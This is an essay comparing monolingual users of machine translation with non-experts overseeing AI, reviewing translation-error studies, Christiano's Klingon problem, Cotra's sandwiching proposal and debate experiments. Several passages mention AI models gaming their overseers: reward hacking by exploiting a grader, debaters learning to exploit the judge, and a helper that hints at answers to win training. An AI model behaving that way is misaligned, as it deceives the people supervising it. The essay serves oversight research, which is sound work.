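# Monolingual users of machine translation as a real-world case of non-expert oversight of AI

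## Relying on a translation one cannot read

Many people who use machine translation can read only one of the two languages, so they cannot compare the translation with the original. For example, a parent who reads no English might bring a child home from an American hospital with a page of translated instructions. The English original has a section headed "Yellow Zone", for days when the child feels unwell, which tells the family which medicines to give. The translation includes the heading and the remark about feeling unwell but omits the instruction about medicines. Nothing on the page looks wrong, so only someone who can read the English will discover the omission.

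The parent is imaginary, but the omission comes from *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), a study of 34 sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital. Professional translators and a Microsoft system each translated the instructions into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Other professional translators then graded the results without knowing which were machine translations. The missing Yellow Zone instruction is one example of an error given the worst grade, which means it harms the patient. In another, "feeding tube" was translated as "test tube".

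The parent is a *monolingual user*, a person who depends on a translation and can read only one of its two languages, though they may speak several others. A *bilingual checker* is a person who can compare the source and translation directly.

The direction of translation also matters. An *inbound* translation brings a text from a language the user cannot read into one they can. An *outbound* translation puts the user's own text into a language they cannot read. Zouhar and Bojar (2019) named this second task and built a test system for it in *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět*. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) add that responsibility differs between the two. Readers of an inbound translation know that a machine produced it and are responsible for interpreting it sensibly. With an outbound translation,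 the author is responsible for whether the reader gets the right message. The hospital page can be outbound for a nurse who reads only English and inbound for the parent, in which case neither of them can check it.

### Fluency and adequacy

*Fluency* is how naturally a translation reads, and *adequacy* is how fully it keeps the meaning of the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, stress that the two require different evidence. Fluency is mostly a property of the output, so anyone who reads the target language well can judge it. Judging adequacy requires comparing the translation with the source, and a monolingual user can read only one of them.

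Suppose a Spanish leaflet reads "No deje de tomar las pastillas aunque se sienta mejor" ("Do not stop taking the tablets even if you feel better"), and the English version comes out as "Stop taking the tablets if you feel better." The English is short and grammatical, but it reverses the advice. A reader who knows no Spanish can check it only against a general idea of what doctors tend to recommend. Experiments on how well lay readers can use such clues include similar sentences. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), a Spanish remark about several small screens becomes "There were several girls in glasses."

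Besides reversals, Gain and colleagues list omitted content, changed names, unsupported additions, and ambiguities that the translation resolves but the source does not. In their example of such an ambiguity, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," it is unclear whose proposal was rejected, so a translation that makes it Mohan's adds a fact. When the target language's grammar forces a choice, several translations may be equally adequate.

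One sound way for monolingual users to test a translation system is to give it something whose answer they already know, but success on such a test is weak evidence that it will accurately translate a language they cannot read. When Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, introduced a translation button, users tried it on codes and strings of symbols. According to *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026), a study of their reactions, users could usually verify those results directly, but they often lacked the knowledge or confidence to judge translations involving everyday languages they barely knew.

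### How the systems translate, and why their errors read well

*Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, which Yao (2026) wrote for Google, describes three generations of the service's technology. Google Translate began in 2006 with statistics on how often words and short phrases occur. It moved to neural networks in 2016 and now also uses Gemini, Google's family of large language models.

A neural translation system learns from paired texts, that is, sentences together with their translations. One English–Czech system in the experiments of Zouhar and colleagues had trained on 58 million genuine pairs, plus 65 million in which a person had written one half and a machine had supplied the other. The system writes its translation piece by piece, a piece being a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, given the source *x* and the pieces it has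 already written. The probability of a whole translation *y* is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the example translations in its data. To translate, the system picks likely pieces of text until it produces an end marker.

A machine translation system chooses each word after the first based on the source and the translation so far. When the source is clear, both point to the same word. When the source is unclear, because a term is rare or the language had little training text, the translation so far still narrows the choice to words people commonly write next, and the system uses one of those. It doesn't have to leave a gap or print a question mark. Wrong words therefore tend to fit the sentence. Language Log's *Machine translators vs. human translators* likewise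 notes that the most probable wording is not always the best, and that people overlook errors more easily when the text sounds human.

Large language models also predict the next piece, but they learn from text of every kind and translate because a user asks them to. The informatics leaders at Seattle Children's preferred a dedicated translation system because they feared hallucination, meaning output with no basis in the source. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025) add in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* that a language model can translate as one step inside a larger task, so the user may not realise that a translation has taken place.

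The clearest evidence that translations can be fluent but wrong comes from languages with little training text. In *ELR-1000* (2025), a dataset built with speakers of endangered Indian languages, nearly all the models scored higher for the fluency of their English than for its adequacy. Gemini translated one speaker's star fruit and fish curry as a dish with bamboo shoot and fish. For the hardest languages, Bodo and Kaman Mishmi, the models wrote recipes entirely different from the originals.

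Griebel and Underwood (2026) found a milder version of this in fiction in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*. Across 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels, the more a translation resembled text that had never been translated, the lower it scored for faithfulness. This held for both human translators and Google Translate. For TranslateGemma, a recent language model, the link was weaker and often not statistically significant. Both measures were computed by software, so the result is suggestive at best.

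The Seattle grades seem to point the other way. Out of 5, the machine translations averaged 2.98 for fluency and 3.81 for adequacy, so the graders found them clumsier than they were inaccurate. But the professional translations show the same order, 3.90 and 4.56, and part of the gap probably lies in how graders use the two scales. The differences between languages are more informative:

| Language | Machine fluency (out of 5) | Sections with errors that could affect care: machine | Same: professional |
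|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.82 | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 3.01 | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 3.02 | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 2.08 | 92% | 13% |

The Somali translation read badly, which gave its readers some reason to distrust it. The Spanish read more smoothly, so its readers would have had less reason to suspect the 10 sections, out of 148, where an error could affect care.

Other systems may do better. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the September 2024 versions of chat and translation tools on four sets of instructions in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found potentially harmful errors from Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate but none from ChatGPT-4. The sample was small, and the systems are now two years old. More recently,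 most of the language models tested on *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, preserved meaning competently in well-resourced languages. Yet the same models did little better than chance at deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, and leaned towards accepting it, so a model that translates well may still be poor at checking translations.

### How many people depend on it

By Yao's figures, more than a billion people use Google to translate around a trillion words each month, across Translate, Search and its camera tools. Other companies' tools would add to that total.

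It is hard to tell how many machine translation users are monolingual. Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.97% of users are not professional translators, but many non-translators can read both languages to some degree. According to Yao, about a third of people who use Translate on a phone do so to learn or practise a language. Most use is also low-stakes. The University of Edinburgh describes a survey in which only about 2% of respondents' translations involved higher-stakes settings, such as dealing with health workers or police, though it also mentions reports that machine translation has damaged credible asylum cases.

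*Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Vieira, 2024) surveyed 2,520 people working in health and social care, legal services, emergency services and the police between February and April 2024. They were recruited through a website that pays research participants. A third had used machine translation at work. This figure is conservative because it includes only the 829 people who gave valid answers to a second questionnaire, out of 998 who initially reported such use. Of those 829, 78% had used it in frontline work or for public-facing information.

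Respondents most often needed to translate from English to Polish. About 93% were native English speakers, and their other languages were mainly French, Spanish and German; few spoke Polish. A nurse who speaks decent French is still a monolingual user when the patient speaks Polish. Even so, 89% felt at least somewhat confident that they could overcome language barriers with machine translation tools, while 72% said no workplace training had ever mentioned the tools. About a third had also, at some point, turned to someone who spoke the language.

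İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen (2026), in *Automatic translation in public services*, asked Finnish public employees similar questions in autumn 2025. Of 449 respondents, 82% had used automatic translation, and about half of those used it at least weekly. Of the users, 52% translated with a chatbot, compared with 10% in the British survey. The Finnish survey was distributed through personal contacts and mailing lists, and its sample does not represent the whole public sector. Unlike Vieira's respondents, most of the Finns worked between languages they knew at least in part (Finnish, Swedish and English), so they could do some checking. They mostly could not check Russian, since some 14% of the users had translated from Finnish into Russian but only six respondents reported knowing the language.

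For many patients, the alternative to a machine translation is no translation. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that only 8% of American patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Telling the other 92% not to rely on a translation they cannot check is of little help to them.

### The comparison with overseeing AI

AI safety researchers study a similar situation in work on *scalable oversight*, the methods people use to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge unaided.

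| Machine translation | Oversight of AI |
|---|---|
| Translation system | AI model |
| Monolingual user | Non-expert overseer |
| Fluency | How convincing an answer looks |
| Adequacy | Whether the answer is right |
| Bilingual checker | Expert |
| A bilingual's later reading of both texts | Ground truth |

Translation is a useful test case because a bilingual can later read both texts and establish how often the monolingual user was wrong. *Sandwiching* experiments, in which assisted non-experts supervise a model and experts then grade the result, need the same kind of check.

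Ground truth here has to come from a person who reads both texts, because automatic scores can depend on something other than accuracy. COMET, a widely used scoring program, compares a translation with the source and a human reference translation. Gain and colleagues gave it good translations and replaced the other two inputs one at a time. For German into English, an unrelated source sentence lowered the average score from 0.89 to 0.85, while an unrelated reference lowered it to 0.43. The score depended far more on resemblance to the reference than on faithfulness to the source. But bilingual readers have trouble agreeing, and Martos and colleagues had their graders work through six practice sets and settle their differences before the real grading began.

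Because people who read both languages can check a translation, much of what oversight researchers ask in the abstract can be studied with evidence. They can study how well people judge a translation when they know only one of its languages, what happens when officials act on a bad one, and whether checking tools improve the result or only the user's confidence. They can also study how much a monolingual person can repair with a machine's help, when hiring a bilingual is worth the cost, and what a translation system learns if it trains on approval from people who cannot check its work. Other questions are who will be left to do the checking and how anyone can know that they are competent. The comparison may not hold at all for an AI system that no living expert can follow, since every language pair in Vieira's survey has people who read both languages.

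## Translation as a test case for supervising AI

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have used translation as an example of their own problem. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, used a version with no bilingual people to describe a case that existing methods seemed unable to handle. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, listed translation among experiments that researchers could try with the models they had. Her version includes bilingual people but does not allow them to help with the training.

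### Christiano's Klingon problem

Christiano uses Klingon, the alien language of *Star Trek*, to stand for a language that no human can translate. In his thought experiment, developers have plenty of text in Klingon and in English, but nobody speaks both languages. The developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in both, and it becomes fluent in both. By then it has presumably learned a good deal about what Klingon words refer to, so it ought to be able to translate Klingon sentences into English, but the developers have no paired texts to train it to do so.

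Christiano wants to train the model in a way that rewards its best attempt at explaining what the Klingon means. He doesn't expect perfect translations, because some Klingon concepts will have no English equivalent and the model will be uncertain about some words. An English reader could still learn from it that a phrase is an idiom for great uncertainty, or that a word names a small animal somewhat like a frog.

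When a model is trained on human feedback, people compare two of its answers, and the model learns to produce more of what they prefer. An English speaker who doesn't know Klingon can judge only the fluency of two explanations of the same Klingon sentence, so this feedback wouldn't reliably train the model for adequacy, or how well an explanation conveys the sentence's meaning.

Another method is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Suppose one debater claims that the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success" and the other claims that it means "minor success". The judge needs a smaller question that would settle the dispute, and there may not be one. The debaters could cite phrases that contain "qapla", but each phrase is weak evidence, so the judge would have to weigh many of them. The judge also can't read the other words in those phrases,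 so the debaters would first have to agree on what those words mean, which may be no easier than agreeing on "qapla".

Christiano also doubts that a model could produce this evidence even if it knew the right answer. People who speak Spanish and English can translate between the two languages without remembering all the books and conversations from which they learned each word.

The model's knowledge of Klingon is therefore an intuition based on a mass of data, with no supporting argument short enough to give a judge. Christiano expects more and more AI knowledge to be like this. For example, a model might report an intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money. Users may fall behind competitors if they ignore it, but if they follow it, they can supervise the model only by waiting to see what happens. Hiring better-informed people to give the feedback works only as long as somebody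 has the relevant knowledge.

Christiano's tentative proposal is to train a second model, a *helper*, which explains Klingon to an English speaker. It might work like this:

1. Researchers take a Klingon passage and hide the next word.
2. The helper explains the visible part in English.
3. The English speaker uses the explanation to guess the hidden word, giving each candidate a probability.
4. Researchers reveal the word. Training favours helpers whose explanations led people to give the right word a high probability.

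The hidden word serves as an answer key that no bilingual had to write. The idea comes from an earlier proposal called *learning the prior*, and in symbols, training looks for the helper *h* with the highest score:

score(h) = log prior(h) + Σ log P(true next word | passage, h)

P is the probability the assisted human assigns to the true word, and the sum is over all passages. The prior is how plausible each possible helper is before anyone tests it on Klingon.

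The proposal also lacks a good prior. Without one, the winning helper might be another copy of the Klingon model that tells the human which word comes next. One reader of the proposal imagined a list of fruit whose next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could name that word outright or claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that people put on pizza. Either hint would lead the human to the right guess without explaining the passage. A good prior would assign such helpers a low probability, but Christiano knew of no credible way to write one for programs this complex and called the plan a vague hope. In a reply to readers, Christiano was slightly more optimistic about translation, where it might be enough to use a crude prior that a helper should mostly explain what terms mean.

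People who study animal communication face a real version of this problem. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation for Understanding Animal Communication* also relies on a prior, an estimate of how likely an English sentence is to translate something a whale might express. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, ask how anyone could check a whale-to-English translator. They give theoretical arguments and some early experimental evidence that the English output alone may suffice for this check if the animals' language is complex enough.

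That is more hopeful than Christiano's account, though it addresses the easier problem of testing a translator that already exists. A test based on output alone also has to distinguish coherence that comes from the whales from coherence that the translator added.

### Cotra's sandwiching proposal

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) wanted a version of the supervision problem that researchers could work on immediately. Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, had learned enough about illness that it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. The problem was how supervisors who might know less medicine than GPT-3 could get its best advice and know when they had it.

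The proposed experiment places a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, which is why Cotra called it sandwiching. Researchers then look for ways to help the less capable group match the judgement of the more capable one. In one of Cotra's three examples, people who can't program train a model to write code. In another, people who know little about a subject such as economics or physics train a model to answer questions about it.

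In the third example, people fluent in English and French first train a model to translate, using their own translations and feedback. Researchers then try to train an equally good model with the help of people who are fluent in one of the languages and either barely know the other or have only a dictionary for it.

Cotra suspected that the second group would need several kinds of help. Other models could explain terms to them or find relevant material, and the translating model could explain its choices in simpler words. Researchers could also split the work among many people, train them, and learn to separate their good judgements from their mistakes.

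In the comments on the proposal, one commenter insisted that the training completely exclude the experts and any data they had produced. Cotra agreed and regretted not stressing this more. The bilinguals represent knowledge that nobody will have once a model surpasses every human. If they corrected even part of the training data, a good result might only show that bilinguals are useful.

The commenter's main worry was that people can't reliably judge results, so training on their approval produces output that looks good but isn't. In the French case, monolingual trainers might reward smooth English that leaves out a sentence of the original, much as the translated hospital instructions left out the medicines. Cotra agreed this was a major problem, but thought that a successful experiment would have to go beyond plain human feedback and that attempts might show how.

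Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher generally pessimistic about the field, saw a use for the experiment. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easy to fool, then have experts, who are harder to fool, check whether it worked. Yudkowsky added that they mustn't try too many times. Each verdict from the experts helps researchers choose their next method, so after enough attempts the experts' knowledge has in effect entered the training.

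The commenter also argued that there is already plenty of evidence on such problems. For example, a business owner who needs a contract knows what it should achieve but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. The equivalent of Cotra's expert is an owner trained in contract law. Although people have had this problem for centuries, the commenter still expected the legally trained owner to get a much better contract.

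This is a good reason not to expect an easy solution. But it is a guess about contracts, and hardly anyone measures how much worse the ordinary client's contract is. Clients also have protections that depend little on understanding the document, such as the lawyer's reputation and the threat of a lawsuit.

### Measuring how much of the gap help closes

The usual measure for such experiments is gap recovered:

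gap recovered = (assisted non-expert − unaided non-expert) / (expert − unaided non-expert)

Suppose monolingual users sort 100 translations into accurate and inaccurate ones. They get 60 right unaided and 75 right with a checking tool, while bilinguals get 90 right. The tool has closed (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half, of the gap between unaided monolingual users and bilinguals. If it had misled the users into getting fewer than 60 right, this fraction would be negative.

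The formula doesn't account for the tool's accuracy on its own. Suppose the tool alone would have sorted 80 translations correctly. Users would then have recovered two-thirds of the gap by accepting all its verdicts, and in that case their own judgement made the results worse. This matters for oversight because a person who does best by always agreeing with a system isn't supervising it.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses the measure to study how much expert feedback training needs. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, its method recovered the whole gap using a tenth of the usual number of expert samples. A strong language model served as the expert. This is an easier goal than Cotra's because the method still depends on expert feedback, though it needs less of it.

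### The first sandwiching test

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the first sandwiching experiment, which the researchers ran at Anthropic. They simplified Cotra's design by having participants only chat with the model instead of training it, and by using existing answer keys in place of experts.

One of the two tasks used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams. Many of the questions need specialist knowledge. The other task used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and gave participants only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

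| | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Gap recovered by participants with the model | 55% | 63% |
| Gap recovered by accepting the model's answers | 26% | 41% |

The last two rows follow from the scores above them and are rough because the expert scores are only estimates. The MMLU expert score is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the QuALITY expert score comes from people who read without a time limit.

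On both tasks, people with the model beat the model alone by about 10 points, so they did more than copy its answers. Some asked it for individual facts before showing it the whole question. Others asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between, and looked for contradictions. For the stories, they asked it to quote the passage that contained the answer and then looked the passage up. A monolingual user can try the first two methods on a translation, but can't use the third because they can't read the source text.

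Two features of the design probably made the results look better than they would be in real use. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked; in real oversight, nobody could tell them the answer. The researchers also excluded one participant from each task who had scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Excluding them is defensible, since sandwiching requires non-experts, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help.

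On MMLU, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model, while their accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%. When the researchers combined the participants' answers in a confidence-weighted vote, answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time.

### Later tests with human judges

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the MMLU data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the model about a question were less likely to get it right. Much of the participants' advantage may have come from a simple policy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This policy works while people can answer questions that the model would get wrong, but stops working as models improve. It is also little help with a text in a language the user can't read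 at all.

Their own experiments used questions on subjects participants were unlikely to know anything about. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a chatbot that had been right 75% of the time when asked directly. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its direct answers. With the answer key as the expert, they recovered 36% of the gap between their initial accuracy and the expert's, and accepting the chatbot's answers would have recovered 44%. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy, but it helped when the chatbot's direct answer was wrong.

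The second experiment included translation. A typical question gave the English sentence "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" and two Lojban versions that differed in a single word. GPT-4 chose one, explaining that it meant crying and the other meant screaming. Participants were told that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always correct, and they had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half of the 106 participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into.

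The lists did not help participants, who scored 73% with them and 74% without. Ten other people who researched the questions without an AI answer also scored 73%. More worryingly, research made the participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They may have confirmed a correct detail in its explanation and taken that as support for its conclusion. A monolingual user who looks up a few words of a translation in a dictionary could make the same mistake. However, the main results combine Lojban with law and surgery, so they don't show how people did on translation alone.

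Debate has produced better results, at least with human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for a set of experiments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers had about half of them start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called *consultancy*, where one AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

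Debate corrected some mistakes, but the judges' accuracy was still less than 8 percentage points above chance. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy to 65.3%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than consultancy, in this case for claims about COVID-19. The benefits were largest for judges whose views already matched the scientific consensus.

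Debate helped AI judges much less than it helped people. When Carro and colleagues replaced the people with models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. A developer who wanted to avoid paying human judges couldn't assume that a weaker model would judge as well.

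None of this answers Christiano's objection about "qapla". According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate has helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. A foreign-language source is similar to a hidden text, except that the judge can't read it even when a debater quotes from it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) warn in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that researchers can learn little about other oversight methods from experiments on debate. They propose comparing methods by how much each favours honest answers over deceptive ones.

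### Training on the judgements of non-experts

Cotra wanted non-experts to train a model, but in most of these experiments they only judge its answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate for training. One model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe it as the first evidence that, compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback, training by debate reduces *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well by exploiting its grader. But they also cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

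*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) adapted sandwiching for people who want a website but know little about software. Its system breaks the project into small decisions and asks the user multiple-choice questions about each. Users can answer that they don't know or don't care. The system then writes a requirements document, which the researchers score by the share of the user's real requirements that it meets.

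With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score rose from 0.359 after ordinary conversation to 0.554, a relative gain of 54%. The gains were smaller with GPT-5 (0.503 to 0.670) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.565 to 0.618). Another language model simulated nearly all the users, and a language model did the scoring. The study with a real user had only one hired non-expert and ten cases, and scores there also rose as the user answered more questions. Experts in this design only grade the finished document. Without a score for an expert steering the same system, we can't calculate how much of the gap between non-experts and experts was recovered.

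The researchers then trained the questioning model to ask fewer questions that users didn't care about. This training used no expert feedback and raised the average score from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding a reward based on the user's full requirements, which a real non-expert couldn't have written down, raised it to 0.559. The first method is close to what Cotra had in mind, but the improvement from it is tiny.

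The method might suit outbound translation, where the author knows what they mean. A system could ask whose proposal was rejected in the sentence about Ravi and Mohan, and a monolingual author could answer. This would remove one source of error before the translation begins, but the author still couldn't tell whether the finished translation was right.

### Has anyone run the translation version?

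Nobody appears to have run Cotra's translation experiment. It would require two translators built from the same model, one trained by bilinguals and the other by monolinguals with help. Bilinguals who had no part in the training would then compare the two. Cotra pointed to 2018 work by Guillaume Lample and colleagues, who trained translators on unpaired text but used no human feedback. Recchia and colleagues had people judge translations but did not train a translator on the results.

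Another closely related paper, *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), reports a small study in which translators assessed machine translations without the source text. Their assessments seemed comparable to bilingual ones. But translators are not typical monolingual users, and the study was about evaluation, not training. Other researchers have had monolingual people correct machine translations, but this does not test whether they can teach a system.

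It is also hard to keep bilingual knowledge out of the experiment. Current language models have already been trained on a huge number of French texts alongside their English translations. Even the dictionary that Cotra allows was written by people who knew both languages, and Bowman and colleagues' stricter rules for sandwiching, which forbid existing written material from experts, seem to exclude it. If the monolinguals trained a model to translate French well, much of the credit might belong to bilinguals whose work was already in its training data.

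Sandwiching only works if the model translates better than the people supervising it. A good test therefore needs a language that the model has learned well from unpaired text and that some people can still translate. The endangered Indian languages in *ELR-1000* have very little translated text, and their speakers could grade the results, but for the hardest of these languages the models invented entire recipes.

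## How people judge a translation without knowing the other language

Nobody seems to have trained a translation system on the judgements of monolingual people, but researchers have measured how good those judgements are. *Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) defines a translation's *believability* as how likely a reader thinks it is to match the meaning of a source they can't understand. The reader is in effect guessing at the translation's adequacy from the clues available.

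### What the clues can reveal

A Spanish clinic might write to a parent, "El martes 12 de mayo su hijo debe tomar dos de sus pastillas a las ocho, salvo que tenga fiebre" ("On Tuesday 12 May your son should take two of his tablets at eight, unless he has a fever"). An English translation could omit the exception for fever, change "two" to "three", or say "your tablets", because the Spanish "sus" can mean "his" or "your". All three versions would be good English, so a parent judging by fluency would miss these errors. The parent could still notice cruder failures, such as a word left in Spanish or a sentence that stops making sense halfway through.

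Readers can catch some errors by checking for contradictions when a text gives the same information twice. If the date came out as "Tuesday 21 May", they could check a calendar and see that something was wrong, and a later mention of two tablets would give them reason to doubt "three". But short messages seldom repeat information, and when a translation omits a clause, the remaining text is usually still consistent.

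Context includes what the reader knows about the writer and the occasion. A parent who takes no tablets would question "your tablets" in a translation, but one who takes some might not. Readers can notice an omission from context only if the text leads them to expect the missing part, as when a numbered list jumps from 2 to 4.

Background knowledge helps readers catch absurd errors. A parent reading a translated dose would question thirty tablets but probably not three. Readers in Martindale and colleagues' study rated "we need a human body. we should eat it" as fluent but didn't believe it. Background knowledge can also make readers doubt a correct translation. In one of the talks used in the study, a film-maker describes a fire and says the negative of one film, "Sputnik", survived because it was downtown. The translation "sputnik was downtown, didn't look, never touched" keeps most of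 this, but readers found it harder to believe than an incorrect translation that called "putnik" "an interactive film".

A reader can judge from a tool's reputation roughly how often it is right, but not whether it is right this time. That reputation also depends on what people have tested. *Machine Translation in the Wild* covers 6,723 comments on Xiaohongshu's new translation button. Of the comments that gave an opinion, 78% were positive, and much of the praise was for how it handled slang and abbreviations. Few people tested it on ordinary language. The launch post's Chinese title meant that the translation function had arrived, but the English next to it was "Translation is coming", so someone who read only the English could reasonably have concluded that it wasn't available yet.

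### How many errors readers miss

Martindale and colleagues had 63 professional translators score machine translations of 28 TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean into English. The translators first scored fluency and believability from the English alone, then compared the English with the source and scored adequacy. Believability correlated with fluency at 0.94 and with adequacy at 0.73. Fluency alone correlated with adequacy at 0.69, so the other clues to believability seem to have added only a little information about adequacy. About 22% of the translations with below-average adequacy were still believable.

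*Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output* (Popović, 2020) examines which errors readers miss. Google, Bing and Amazon systems translated 222 English film and product reviews into Croatian and Serbian. Annotators marked everything they couldn't understand in the translations, then about two weeks later marked every difference in meaning from the English. Of the words with a seriously wrong meaning, 30% had seemed perfectly clear on the first reading, and another 25% had seemed only slightly odd. Ambiguous words were the most common cause of the errors that seemed clear. For example, a film about a mummy's ghost became one about a mother's ghost.

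Omissions were much harder to notice. By Popović's figures, annotators who saw only the translation missed nearly nine in ten. When they suspected an omission, they were wrong about two-thirds of the time. They also rejected some correct words, often because a nearby error had made the whole sentence confusing.

The annotators in both studies knew both languages. A Serbian reader who knows English may suspect that "mother" in a horror film is a mistranslation of "mummy", but a monolingual reader can't make that guess. Monolingual readers would therefore probably miss more errors than these figures suggest, at least with systems of the same quality.

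### The museum experiment

Martindale and Carpuat (2018) were the first to report, in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, that fluency errors reduce trust in a system more than adequacy errors do. They showed 89 people five translations of news stories, each followed by a human translation of the same text. Depending on the group, the fourth translation was good, clumsy or misleading. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation and recovered after the next good one. The misleading translation had no significant effect on trust, even after readers had seen the correct version. But this was a small pilot with one example of each error, and readers had nothing at stake. The researchers also didn't check whether readers had noticed that the two versions differed in meaning.

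*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* describes a larger experiment in which errors had consequences. The participants were 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Of these, 63 knew no Spanish, 353 knew some and 36 knew it well. They had to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum and find something she had lost.

In each of four rounds, visitors read a short Spanish message about where she had been, along with an English translation. They rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place, and rated their confidence. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The first and last translations were accurate. The second and third contained one of three kinds of error, depending on the visitor's group:

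- **A fluency error that didn't affect the choice.** "I looked at a string instrument in a display case" became "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase."
- **An adequacy error that didn't affect the choice.** "I went up to the third floor" became "Take it to the third floor." Only one picture showed the third floor.
- **An adequacy error that pointed to the wrong picture.** "I saw a story come to life" became "I saw history come to life." One picture showed an illuminated storybook and the other showed a historical speech.

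The results depended on how much Spanish people knew. In this table, "noticed" means visitors rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the accurate ones.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Chose worse after misleading errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Yes |
| Some | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | Yes | Yes | No |

The researchers report effect sizes as changes in log-odds. Misleading errors changed the log-odds of choosing the right picture by −2.18, which multiplies the odds by about 0.11 (e^−2.18). Someone with a 90% chance of choosing correctly after an accurate translation would have about a 50% chance after a misleading one. Fluency errors changed the log-odds of a higher quality rating by −2.97, so the odds were about a twentieth of those for an accurate translation.

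Surprisingly, visitors with no Spanish failed to notice the fluency errors, even though English speakers had spotted them in earlier checks using the English alone. The small sample may explain this. The 63 people were split into three groups, with only about 21 for each kind of error, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Or people who know no Spanish may assume that odd wording comes from the original.

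Visitors who knew more Spanish were more confident in their choices, but the kind of error made no significant difference to confidence. Visitors misled by a translation were about as sure as those who had read an accurate one. The researchers conclude that people with little Spanish over-rely on translations because they don't know what else to do, not because they are especially confident in them. This is plausible, but the study's design also left visitors little alternative, since they had to pick a picture and couldn't ask a Spanish speaker.

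### Learning from mistakes

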